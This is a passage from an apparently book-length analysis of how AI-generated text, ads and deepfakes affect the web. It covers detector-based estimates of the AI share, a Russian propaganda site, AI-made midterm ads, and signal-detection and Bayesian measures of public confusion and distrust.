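Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) made the broadest count so far in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. They used the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves copies of web pages, and drew 33 monthly samples between August 2022 and May 2025. They aimed for 10,000 addresses a month, with no more than one from any site. They counted a page as new in the month the Archive first saved it. They took the longest paragraph from each page and dropped the page if that paragraph had fewer than 100 words or wasn't in English.

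The researchers tried four detectors and chose Pangram v3, a commercial product that sorts text into AI-generated, AI-assisted and human-written. By the first half of 2025, it classified about 35 percent of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from roughly zero before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

Dolezal and colleagues describe no correction for detector errors. Pangram made no mistakes in their tests on texts of more than 50 words, but they tested only 20 AI texts and 20 human texts at each length. A detector that wrongly flags 14 percent of human texts would still classify all 20 human texts correctly about one time in twenty.

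The monthly samples from before ChatGPT are better evidence of how often the detector raises false alarms. People wrote nearly all the text on the web then, so almost anything it flagged would have been a false alarm, and it flagged hardly any text. Its specificity was therefore probably close to 1, at least for the human writing of 2022. Missed AI text is the larger concern, and the true share may be somewhat above 35 percent. With perfect specificity and a sensitivity of 0.90, for example, it would be 39 percent.

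The 35 percent includes pages from people who publish thousands of them without reading them, which is much like flooding. But it may also include articles that people wrote themselves and then asked a chatbot to polish, which is quite different.

### What changed as the AI share rose

Dolezal and colleagues then tested six common beliefs about what AI text is doing to the web. For each belief, they calculated a measure for every monthly sample and checked whether it rose or fell with the AI share. They also surveyed 853 American adults about the same beliefs.

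| Belief | Monthly measure | Correlation with AI share | Statistically significant? | Americans who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas is shrinking | How similar pages are in meaning | 0.47 | Yes | 61% |
| Factual errors are more common | Share of claims that fact-checkers refuted | −0.19 | No | 75% |
| Writing is artificially cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | Yes | 72% |
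| Articles link to fewer sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | No | 70% |
| Texts are longer but say less | How far a program can compress the text | −0.02 | No | 61% |
| Individual styles are disappearing | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | No | 83% |

The researchers measured similarity in meaning by using a language model to turn each page into a list of numbers, then comparing the lists. Identical pages score 1, and pages on unrelated subjects score around 0. Pairs of AI pages averaged 0.070, a third higher than the 0.053 for pairs of other pages, but two AI pages picked at random still had very little in common. The difference in tone was larger, with AI pages averaging a positivity score of 0.70, against 0.34 for the rest.

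These direct comparisons between AI pages and other pages are more informative than the monthly correlations. The AI share rose over the whole period, so anything else that rose between 2022 and 2025 will correlate with it, even if the two are unrelated. For example, if online shops made up a growing share of the pages that the Archive saved, new pages would have become more cheerful and more alike even if people had written every word. The significance tests don't solve this problem, because they count each month as independent evidence when both series are drifting slowly. Comparing AI and human pages on the same subject would rule out some of these explanations, but only a causal baseline could show what the web would have looked like without AI.

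The lack of a link with factual errors is the most surprising result and the one with the weakest evidence. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracted up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 paid annotators looked for evidence on them. Each annotator covered five pages, so together they checked at most 250 pages, or fewer than eight for each month. If one claim in twenty is false, a month's claims include about two false ones, and one extra error raises that month's error rate by half. A real increase could easily go unnoticed in data this noisy. The measure also left out claims with too little evidence either way, and it couldn't catch true but misleading statements like those that caused most of the harm in the vaccine study.

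Dolezal and colleagues present the 75 percent who believe errors are increasing as an example of public perception diverging from the evidence. The published answers to that question add up to 110 percent, so the figure may be a little off. But the survey asked people whether they were encountering false information more often, while the web analysis gave every new site the same weight regardless of how many visitors it had. Errors could have become more common in what people read even if they hadn't become more common on the average new website.

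### From supply to exposure

AI-generated content can be a large share of what is available but a tiny share of what people use. CGTrader is an online marketplace where game developers and film editors buy 3D models. *The Economy Has Spoken* (Tangermann, 2026), an article for the news site Futurism, reports that AI-generated items make up one in six of the models on offer there but bring in only $1 of every $90 in revenue. The average AI item earns about one-eighteenth as much as the average human-made one. Part of the gap may reflect lower prices. Buyers are also choosier than readers, since they inspect a product before paying for it, while readers may see nothing wrong with a free web page that answers their question.

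Platforms hold most of the data needed to measure exposure. The most useful change would be to sample views instead of pages. A search engine or social network could select a million views at random, run a detector on the items shown, and apply the same correction as before. This would give the AI share of what people see, because each item's chance of being sampled would be proportional to its views.

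Three further records would make that figure more useful. Time on screen would distinguish reading from scrolling past. An anonymous code for each user would show whether everyone sees a little AI content or a few people see a great deal, which matters if repeated exposures have diminishing effects. A record of whether each item reached the user through a search, a recommendation or a friend would show whether the platform's ranking was promoting it. Outsiders can approximate some of this by paying people to install software that records the pages they visit, but those who agree may not browse like other people.

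### A propaganda site before and after AI

Propaganda sites have a motive to publish in bulk, and one of them, DC Weekly, switched to AI while researchers could observe its output. It posed as a Washington news outlet, with invented journalists, but belonged to a Russian influence operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023, about 94 a day.

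Until 20 September, DC Weekly copied articles almost word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and the Russian broadcaster RT. Its operators then started using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories with a slant. The wording was new, but the facts, quotations and images still matched articles elsewhere, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The operators sometimes published the model's notes by mistake, including one explaining that an article favoured Republicans and portrayed Democrats negatively, as instructed.

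Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. This is a cautious estimate, because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch and Wack and colleagues measured the increase against the busier period before that. The range of topics also widened, and the average score for how many subjects an article mixed rose from 0.29 to 0.45.

To see whether quality had suffered, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Both sets persuaded readers, did not differ significantly in how persuasive they were, and left readers finding the site equally credible. So AI let the operators publish far more without making the articles less convincing. Other things may have changed at the site that September, as Wack and colleagues acknowledge, and the war in Gaza soon gave every news outlet more to write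 about.

None of this measures how many people read the extra articles, but the operation may not have needed many people to read them. Wack and colleagues think most of the content was probably there to make DC Weekly look like a working newspaper, so that the operators could plant invented stories on it. They planted over a dozen, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of Congress, repeated it. If Wack and colleagues are right, articles that nobody reads can still do harm by lending credibility to the few that people do read. The survey couldn't test this because it asked about individual articles, not a whole site.

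### AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms

Political ads are easier to link to an audience because campaigns pay to reach people. Several times before the November 2026 midterms, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks American election ads, counted ads made at least partly with AI.

| Count | AI-made ads found | Spending on them | Ads with no AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | 52% |
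| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| To 11 October | 220 | Over $137 million | Over 70% |

The May figures come from the group's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and a later update, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), which also contains the September figures. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the October count and notes that the group had found less than $50,000 of such spending in 2024. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), published after the election, gives a total more than 3,000 times that of 2024 and reports that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the ads.

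The Wesleyan researchers compiled these numbers without a detector, by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and having staff watch for signs of AI. They stress that the result is an undercount. Nobody can correct the count without knowing what share of AI ads these methods catch. Some of the growth between May and October may also reflect more press attention and staff getting better at spotting AI.

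The spending figures exaggerate in another respect. They include everything a campaign spent on showing an ad, even if the only AI in it was a stock shot of a handshake. Such an ad counts in the same way as one with a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. The 3,000-fold increase also starts from almost nothing. Total ad spending for the election had passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so AI-made ads accounted for less than 3 percent of it.

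Spending allows a rough estimate of exposure. At the 5 cents a view that Chen and colleagues assumed for YouTube ads, $187 million buys about 3.7 billion views, or about 14 for each American adult. This leaves out unpaid views. PolitiFact describes six AI-generated ads mocking Texas candidate James Talarico that one group posted online within several days, and anyone who shares one adds to its audience for free.

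### The argument that supply isn't the constraint

Some researchers think that even accurate counts of AI content are a poor guide to harm. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that producing more misinformation leads people to consume more only if it was scarce before or people wanted more than they could find. They see no sign of either. False stories were already easy to write and free to read, and most went unnoticed. The average internet user consumes very little misinformation, while a small group of very active users consumes most of it. These users tend to distrust institutions or be strong partisans, and they can already find plenty of misinformation that suits them. People's attention is also limited, so more content can't make them look at more things.

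In a separate argument about quality, Simon and colleagues point out that AI can help journalists as well as propagandists, and that people see far more reliable news than misinformation. Suppose somebody reads 95 reliable articles and 5 false ones. If AI makes reliable articles 1 percent more appealing and she reads about one more of them, false articles would have to become about 20 percent more appealing for her to read one more of those too. They estimate that AI would generally have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to balance the two effects, and they know of no reason to expect such a large difference.

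Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, after three more years of AI development. They expect AI mostly to reinforce existing habits. They predict that most people will still consume little political news and that shifting public opinion durably and at scale will remain difficult.

Much of the evidence supports them. Links that fact-checkers had flagged drew only 0.3 percent of the views in the Facebook study, and eight weeks of covert persuasion barely changed the opinions of people who used the chatbot almost every day. DC Weekly was already filling its pages by copying and pasting, which costs almost nothing. They have a strong case that a greater supply of false stories would not cause large shifts in political opinion.

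The argument is weaker against other kinds of harm. The claim about demand applies to misinformation that people seek out because it suits their views, but most of the AI-generated pages in the Internet Archive are probably not that kind of content. Someone who searches for how to bleed a radiator will open one of the first few results. If AI pages take over those positions, she will read more of them in place of other pages, without wanting anything new or spending more time online. Whether this leaves her worse off depends on which pages are better, which in turn depends on how cheap AI generation affects the quality of websites and who runs them.

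The ratio of 20 to 1 or more also doesn't rule out confusion, because a reader who sees an extra false article and an extra reliable one can end up with the same best guess but be less certain of it.

Simon and colleagues discuss one form of distrust, the *liar's dividend*, which is the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. They argue that it doesn't depend on AI, because people could fake photographs long before, and that partisanship and existing trust matter more to whether the excuse works. It's true that fakes were possible before AI, but the excuse may become more believable as they become more common, which the argument doesn't cover. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that AI ads may tempt voters to give up believing anything. A voter could react that way after only hearing about the ads on the news.

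Finite attention also makes it more likely that AI content will do harm by slowing down checking. If people have little time to check what they read, anything that slows them down takes up a larger share of that time. Courts, journals and government offices also can't ignore submissions just because nobody wanted them.

The sceptics acknowledge limits to their case. Simon and colleagues rely mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and they can't rule out larger effects elsewhere, good or bad. Nyhan and colleagues expect AI to matter most where it lets groups with few resources produce and monitor content they couldn't before, and where a state controls how companies develop the models. Such a state could build its preferred account of events into a chatbot and wouldn't have to compete for an audience, because users would come with their own questions.

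## Measuring confusion

The resident who read dozens of contradictory posts about lead in her town's taps became less certain without changing her best guess. Researchers can detect this harm by asking people to sort true items from false ones, or to say how sure they are.

### Telling true from false

In a typical sorting test, participants mark each of a set of real and invented headlines as true or false. The simplest way to score the test is to count correct answers, but that count mixes how well people tell true headlines from false ones with how readily they believe headlines in general. As *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition* (2026) points out, someone who believes everything and someone who believes nothing can get the same score. If half the headlines are true, both get 50 percent.

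Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell true from false from their general readiness to believe. *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, by Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, explains how to apply it to headlines. The theory assumes that true headlines seem more plausible to a reader than false ones on average, although some true headlines seem less plausible than some false ones. It also assumes that the reader believes any headline that seems plausible enough to pass their personal threshold.

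Researchers can work out both the overlap and the threshold from two figures. The *hit rate* is the share of true headlines that the reader believes, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of false headlines that they believe. Discernment (d′) and response bias (c) are then:

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

*c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] ÷ 2*

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre. A proportion of 0.50 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, and 0.16 becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the reader can't tell true from false at all, and a higher d′ means they can tell them apart better. c is positive when the reader leans towards disbelief and negative when they lean towards belief.

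Suppose a group of readers believes 80 percent of true headlines and 30 percent of false ones. Since z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.30) is −0.524, d′ is 0.842 + 0.524, or 1.37, and c is −(0.842 − 0.524) ÷ 2, or −0.16. The table compares these readers with two groups exposed to different kinds of high-volume AI content.

| Readers | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
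| Baseline | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| After a flood that causes distrust | 65% | 17% | 1.34 | 0.28 |
| After a flood that causes confusion | 69% | 42% | 0.70 | −0.15 |

The distrustful readers have become warier of all headlines, but no better at telling true from false. They now believe 17 percent of false headlines, down from 30 percent, but reject 35 percent of true ones, up from 20 percent. A test that counted only belief in falsehoods would score this change as a success. The confused readers have kept almost the same threshold for believing a headline, but their discernment has halved.

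The same problem arises when researchers test ways to protect people from misinformation. *Inoculation* uses games or videos to teach people the tricks that manipulators use. Critics worried that it might only make people suspicious of everything. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation* (2026) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that inoculation improved discernment without making people more sceptical overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of an earlier reanalysis of only eight studies.

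Many researchers use a simpler measure of discernment, the gap between the two belief rates, which is 50 points for the baseline readers. But the gap also depends on how sceptical people are. A reader with the same d′ of 1.37 and a very high threshold, a c of 1.5, would believe 21 percent of true headlines and 1 percent of false ones. This reader can tell true from false as well as the baseline readers can, but the gap is only about 20 points, so extreme distrust would look like confusion on this measure.

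Partisanship can create the same illusion in d′ itself. Suppose a voter has a d′ of 1.37 both for headlines that flatter her party and for headlines that embarrass it, but accepts the first kind easily (c = −1) and the second kind reluctantly (c = 1). If a researcher pools equal numbers of the two kinds, she believes 67 percent of the true headlines and 33 percent of the false ones, which gives a d′ of 0.85. A flood of partisan material that made her more one-sided could therefore look as if it had confused her. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* by measuring "myside bias" separately from a person's sensitivity to truth and their general threshold.

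The formulas also fail when someone gets every item of one kind right, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. The usual correction replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items of that kind. A reader who believes all ten true headlines then gets a hit rate of 0.95. With so few items, the correction strongly affects the result, so a serious test of discernment needs many headlines per person.

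### How sure people are

A true-or-false answer doesn't show a change from "almost certainly true" to "probably true". *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) asked 304 people to rate their belief in a claim from 0 to 100 percent before and after reading an AI-written response. The study recorded a "belief switch" if someone changed sides, and a "belief shift" for how far they moved. Someone who goes from 90 to 60 percent has shifted by 30 points without switching. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone moved people most, while highly confident ones shifted beliefs but caused fewer switches.

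To measure confusion, Wu and colleagues' scale would need to allow an answer of 50 percent, where a thoroughly confused person would want to put the slider. They excluded that answer because they wanted participants to take a side.

Percentages also let researchers check *calibration*, or whether people are as sure as they should be. If someone is well calibrated, about 90 percent of the claims they rate as 90 percent likely turn out to be true. If a reader gives 40 claims a 90 percent chance each and only 28 of them (70 percent) are true, she is overconfident by 20 points.

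Calibration alone doesn't show how much somebody knows. A person who answers "50 percent" to everything is perfectly calibrated on a test in which half the claims are true. The *Brier score* reflects both knowledge and calibration. It squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false) for each claim and averages the results, so lower scores are better. Answering "50 percent" every time scores 0.25. The overconfident reader also scores 0.25, because her overconfidence cancelled the advantage her knowledge gave her. If she had said 70 percent each time, she would have scored 0.21.

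If a flood of AI content makes a reader worse at telling true claims from false ones, and her confidence falls to match, she is still well calibrated. She knows she can't tell, and may ask someone who can. The same fall in d′ is more dangerous for a reader who stays as confident as before, because he has no reason to ask.

### Several possible answers

When a question has more than two possible answers, researchers can ask people to divide 100 percent among them and calculate the *entropy*, a measure of how widely someone's belief is spread:

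*entropy = −(the sum, over all answers, of p × log₂ p)*

Here *p* is the probability the person assigns to an answer. Entropy is zero when the person is certain and 1 bit when they split their probability evenly between two answers.

Suppose the reader who was 80 percent sure of the investigators' account of a plane crash gives the other 20 percent to a single alternative, such as bad weather. Her entropy is 0.72 bits, the same as if she were choosing between 1.6 equally likely explanations. Propagandists then circulate five more explanations, each of which takes 4 percentage points from the investigators' account. She still considers that account by far the most likely, at 60 percent, but her entropy has risen to 1.84 bits, equivalent to 3.6 equally likely explanations. A survey that asked only which account she believed would miss this increase in her uncertainty.

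For a question with a numerical answer, it is easier to ask someone for the lowest and highest values they consider plausible. The resident's range for the share of taps with too much lead became seven times as wide, going from 8–12 percent to 2–30 percent.

Researchers have to calculate these measures for each person before averaging them. If half a town is certain that the water is safe and half is certain that it isn't, the average belief is 50 percent, and its entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. But nobody in the town is uncertain. They disagree, and helping them would require a different approach from helping people who are unsure.

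The simplest measure of confusion is a "don't know" option, but it is the hardest to interpret. People choose it because they are uncertain, because they have never thought about the question, or because they want to finish the survey. It can also distort d′. If a flood of AI content makes readers answer "don't know" to every difficult headline, and the researcher drops those answers, readers' discernment may appear to improve because only the easy headlines remain. A researcher who allows the option should report how many people chose it alongside d′.

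### When uncertainty is correct

A rise in any of these measures of uncertainty is not necessarily harmful. In the first hour after a plane crash, nobody should be 80 percent sure of the cause, and it is reasonable for a reader to spread their belief over six explanations. If their belief is still spread that widely after investigators have recovered the flight recorders and published their findings, the reader is confused. To tell reasonable uncertainty from confusion, a researcher needs a benchmark for how certain people can be, given the available evidence.

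Easily made fakes make confusion harder to measure because they can weaken the evidence itself. Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that realistic fake videos reduce how much information videos in general carry to viewers. Part of his reasoning, reported in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), is that people trust recordings partly because they have been much harder to fake than a sketch or a spoken claim. Fallis explains in *Seeing is not believing* that people don't have time to verify everything, so they need some sources they can trust without checking, and video has been one of them.

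His argument compares two probabilities. One is the chance that a video of an event would exist if the event had happened, and the other is the chance that it would exist if the event hadn't. The first divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*, and the higher it is, the more the video tells a viewer. Bayes' rule then gives the belief that a viewer should have after watching:

*odds after watching = odds before watching × likelihood ratio*

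Suppose a voter thinks there is a 10 percent chance that her mayor took a bribe, or odds of 1 to 9. She then sees a video that appears to show the mayor taking the money. If such a video is 100 times more likely to exist when the bribe happened than when it didn't, her odds become 100 to 9, and she should be 92 percent sure. If fakes have reduced that to 10 times, her odds become 10 to 9, and she should be 53 percent sure.

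Volume alone can cause that drop. Suppose there are 2,000 rumours of bribery, of which 200 are true, and genuine videos exist for 100 of the true ones. If forgers have made convincing videos for 9 of the 1,800 false rumours, 100 of the 109 videos are genuine, or 92 percent. If forgers then make ten times as many fakes of the same quality, the genuine share falls to 100 of 190, or 53 percent.

A persuasion test would wrongly suggest that fakes had become less dangerous, because a sensible viewer now believes each one with 53 percent confidence, down from 92. The harm is that she also doubts genuine videos, so a voter with real footage of a corrupt mayor can no longer prove much with it. The viewer's doubt is reasonable, and urging her to be more confident would only mislead her. The remedy has to make video reliable evidence again, for example by letting her see that a broadcaster has checked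 it. Among videos that pass a careful check, the ratio of genuine videos to fakes can stay high however many fakes circulate elsewhere.

### How far the argument reaches

Fallis compares fakes to harmless snakes whose stripes imitate those of the venomous coral snake. The more imitators there are, the less a predator can learn about the danger from the stripes. In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022), Atencia-Linares and Artiga use the same biology to argue against him. They accept that deepfakes reduce the information in videos, but argue that the loss may be negligible, because signals in nature persist despite a good deal of deception.

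They name four things that keep signals honest. Senders and receivers often both want accurate information, as when someone advertises a flat with photographs. Some signals are physically hard to fake, some cost more to fake than to send honestly, and some communities punish cheats, as newspapers do when a photographer alters a picture. Even a signal that is usually false can be worth trusting. A bee that loses little by visiting a flower without pollen, but a lot by missing one with pollen, should keep visiting even if most of the flowers are fakes.

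The difficulty of making deepfakes offers less protection now than it did in 2022, when Atencia-Linares and Artiga wrote that a convincing one required a graphics processor, editing skills, a lot of time and plenty of footage of the target. Tools that generate video from a typed description have since removed most of these requirements. Shared interests and the threat of punishment still discourage people from faking many kinds of video, such as those of holiday flats. They work least well when somebody gains from deceiving people and is unlikely to get caught, as with an anonymous video of a mayor taking a bribe.

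It is also unclear which fakes a researcher should count. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, points out that most deepfakes at the time were pornographic, and that these do little to weaken a video of a politician's speech as evidence. Unconvincing fakes don't matter much either, and a fake that fools a novice may not fool an expert. He then asks whether the threat comes from the fakes that exist or from people's ability to make them. Counting existing fakes misses a case in which a politician's opponents are about to fake an embarrassing video and drop the plan only because a genuine one turns up first. A viewer who believes the genuine video is right, but could easily have been fooled. Yet the ability to make fakes is not enough on its own to stop people learning from videos, because people have long been able to doctor photographs and still learn from them.

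Harris concludes that what matters is how likely fakes are to exist in a given environment. This explains why a video of a politician using a slur deserves more doubt than one of the same politician uttering a platitude. Both are equally easy to fake, but someone is much more likely to fake the slur. Harris's conclusion also fits Fallis's ratio, whose denominator is a probability, not a count. A web-wide total of AI-made videos is therefore a poor substitute for an estimate of how often people fake the kind of event in question.

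### A fake Obama

An experiment published in 2020 was one of the first to test whether a political deepfake deceives people or leaves them unsure. It used a 2018 BuzzFeed video in which a synthetic Barack Obama calls Donald Trump a rude name. Halfway through, the comedian Jordan Peele appears and reveals that he is supplying the voice. The researchers randomly assigned 2,005 British adults to watch either the full video or one of two clips that ended before the reveal, then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump that name.

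| Version watched | "Yes" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 4-second clip, no reveal | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| 26-second clip, no reveal | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Full video with reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% |

People who saw a deceptive clip were no more likely to believe that Obama had said it than people who saw the reveal. But they were 8 to 9 percentage points more likely to say that they didn't know, and this uncertainty was associated with lower trust in news on social media.

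The experiment had no group that watched an unrelated video or none at all, which weakens the common summary that deepfakes cause uncertainty more than deception. The reveal may have reduced people's uncertainty, in which case the clips may have added little or none. The question also asked whether Obama had *ever* used the word. Nobody knows everything he has said in private, so "I don't know" is a reasonable answer even for someone who recognized the fake. That should have raised the figures in all three groups about equally, so it affects the 35 percent more than the difference between groups.

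The fake was also implausible and, by current standards, crude. Researchers have since asked people to sort sets of real and fake videos. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the evidence on deepfakes, cites work by Köbis and colleagues in which people did no better than chance (a d′ of about zero) and overestimated their ability. This is worse than the uncertainty in the Obama experiment, because people who wrongly think they can spot a fake have little reason to check. But the two kinds of test measure different things. Someone may be unable to tell whether a video is real and still know that its claim is false, because it contradicts what they know about the person in it.

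### Looking it up

People who are unsure about a story often search for it online, as media literacy campaigns advise. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments on whether searching helps. They selected popular articles from mainstream and low-quality sources, mostly within two or three days of publication, and had professional fact-checkers rate them at about the same time as the participants. Both groups could rate an article as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine.

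In studies 1 and 5, the researchers asked only one of two groups to search before rating an article, then compared the groups. In the other three, the same people rated an article, searched, and rated it again. Study 3 reused the articles from study 2 three to six months later, to give fact-checkers time to catch up. Study 4 used only stories about COVID-19.

| Study | Change in share rating false articles "true", in points | Change in share rating true articles "true", in points |
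|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people, before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. Same people, months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. Same people, COVID-19 stories | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5. Separate groups, searches recorded | +10.7 | +15 |

Searching increased belief in false stories in every study. In study 1, belief rose by 5.7 points, from roughly 30 to 36 percent, which is a 19 percent increase. In study 2, 17.6 percent of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly called it true changed to "false". Searching also reduced uncertainty among people who couldn't decide at first, but more of them moved to the wrong answer than to the right one.

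The second column of changes shows that in studies 1 and 5, searching raised belief in true articles more than belief in false ones. It looks like people became more willing to believe any article, not worse at telling true from false. This is the opposite of what happened with the distrustful readers who seemed to improve. In studies 2 to 4, belief in false articles rose more, so people got worse at telling the two apart. But these studies compare people only with their own earlier answers, so some of the change may have come from judging the articles a second time.

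Unreliable search results may explain why searching can mislead people. In Study 5, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results. Of those searching about a false article, 38 percent saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15 percent of those searching about a true one. Among people for whom at least one link in ten led to an unreliable news site, searching was associated with more belief in falsehoods. It made no difference among people who saw only very reliable sites. But people weren't randomly assigned their results, and those with weaker digital skills tended to get worse ones, so this comparison doesn't prove that the links changed their minds.

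The wording of a search strongly affected its results. When people pasted in a false article's headline or address, 77 percent of searches returned at least one unreliable source, compared with 21 percent of other searches. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included "engineered" before "famine" returned an unreliable result 63 percent of the time, while searches for "famine" without it never did. Reliable outlets don't use the phrase, so searches for it mostly return pages from those who do. Researchers call this lack of reliable pages a *data void*.

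Aslett and colleagues ran these searches before ChatGPT existed, so the results are not evidence about AI content. But volume should matter in data voids even if hardly anyone reads the average page. A propagandist who coins a phrase can now have AI write fifty differently worded articles that use it, and a careful reader who checks the first will find that the others seem to confirm it. To test this, researchers could repeat study 5 and randomly vary how many such articles appear in the search results. They would also need to include the AI-written answers that search engines now put above the links, and count how many participants give up searching from fatigue.

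### Whether test headlines resemble the news

Many sorting tests contain equal numbers of true and false headlines so that researchers can measure belief in each with the same precision. Aslett and colleagues note that real-world news is much less evenly divided, and researchers disagree about how much this matters.

Balanced tests can measure d′ because, in principle, it doesn't depend on the mix of true and false items. It combines the belief rate for true items with the belief rate for false items, and a researcher can measure each separately. But the results can mislead when they are used to judge how much harm a change has done. The next table compares how often the three groups of readers from earlier would judge an article correctly on a balanced test and in a news diet that is 5 percent false.

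| Readers | Correct on a balanced test | Correct when 5% of articles are false |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 80% |
| Distrust | 74% | 66% |
| Confusion | 64% | 68% |

On the balanced test, distrust appears almost harmless and confusion much worse, but in the more realistic diet, distrust does slightly more damage than confusion. Out of 2,000 articles, the distrustful readers believe 13 fewer false ones than the baseline readers but reject 285 more true ones. Their wariness would be worthwhile only if believing a false article did at least 22 times as much harm as rejecting a true one. That could be true of a fake cancer cure but is unlikely for most news. If a flood of AI content raised the share of false articles well above 5 percent, some extra wariness would make sense for ordinary news too.

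The mix may also change how participants behave. Those who notice that half the headlines are absurd will probably become more suspicious than they are at home, so the test will overstate their everyday scepticism. This makes it harder to interpret a finding by Bertram Gawronski and two colleagues, described in the John Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's Mirror Image*, that bias more often leads people to doubt truths than to accept falsehoods. They also conclude that people are quite good at telling true from false, but that result depends on how difficult the false items are. A test made of notorious hoaxes will give a higher d′ than one made of the slightly wrong pages someone might find when looking up how to bleed a radiator.

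Choosing articles by popularity, as Aslett and colleagues did, improves on choosing them by hand, but about 27 percent of the ratings they analysed in study 1 were still of false or misleading articles. A better method would be to draw items at random from what people actually saw, add extra false ones so there are enough to measure, and weight the results to match the real proportions of true and false items.

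Even that would leave out statements that are accurate but misleading. The *Chicago Tribune* headline about a doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination was true, so a true-or-false test would mark a reader correct for believing it. If she also concludes that the vaccine probably killed him, the test cannot record her mistake.

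## Measuring distrust

Researchers measure distrust in three ways. They ask people how much they trust a newspaper, or the news in general. They show people particular stories and record which ones they believe, as in the tests that produce d′ and c. Or they track behavior, such as which sites people visit and which subscriptions they cancel.

These measures can disagree because each depends on more than trust. Someone who says she distrusts "the news" may be thinking of a channel she never watches. When she judges a headline, she also draws on what she knows about the subject. What she reads also depends on habit, price, convenience and how much she trusts the alternatives.

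The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) found that only 20 percent of people surveyed in 48 countries and territories trust AI chatbots' answers, yet weekly use of chatbots for news had risen from 7 to 10 percent in a year. Simon (2026) offers an explanation in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, based on a separate survey of nine countries. When asked why they use AI, 64 percent of people chose faster and easier answers, and only 21 percent said it gave them more reliable information than other sources.

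Measured trust also depends on who is asked. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, an article on the 48-country survey, reports that 44 percent of people who use chatbots for news trust AI-generated news. In Simon's survey, the figure for such users was 72 percent. A researcher could therefore correctly report trust in chatbots as 20, 44 or 72 percent.

### A quiz for newspaper readers

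The clearest case of trust and behaviour moving in opposite directions comes from an experiment at *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) describes how 17,199 people, all but 1,004 of them subscribers, took a short picture quiz on the newspaper's website in February and March 2025.

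The researchers randomly assigned people one of two quizzes. The AI quiz showed three pairs of pictures and asked which picture in each pair was AI-generated; people could also answer "both" or "none." The control quiz used similar pairs of real pictures and asked which countries they came from. People got 88 percent of the control questions right but only 28 percent of the AI questions, barely better than guessing at random among the four answers.

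Everyone then answered questions about misinformation and trust. Concern about misinformation was about 0.3 SD higher after the AI quiz, although it was already around 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 6 in the control group. Trust was lower for every source the researchers asked about, including the newspaper that ran the quiz.

| Source | Trust in the control group (0 to 3) | Effect of the AI quiz |
|---|---|---|
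| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | 2.91 | −0.019 |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | −0.023 |
| *Bild* (tabloid) | 0.82 | −0.049 |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 |

Campante, Durante and colleagues have published two figures for the overall fall in trust. The abstract of their original paper (2025) gives 0.1 SD, while their slides from July 2026 give 0.05 SD. The figures probably differ because they were divided by different standard deviations. The falls for single sources are between 0.04 and 0.07 SD. An index that averages all six sources varies less from person to person, so a similar fall in points comes to 0.09 SD. By either figure, the effect on trust was much smaller than the effect on concern.

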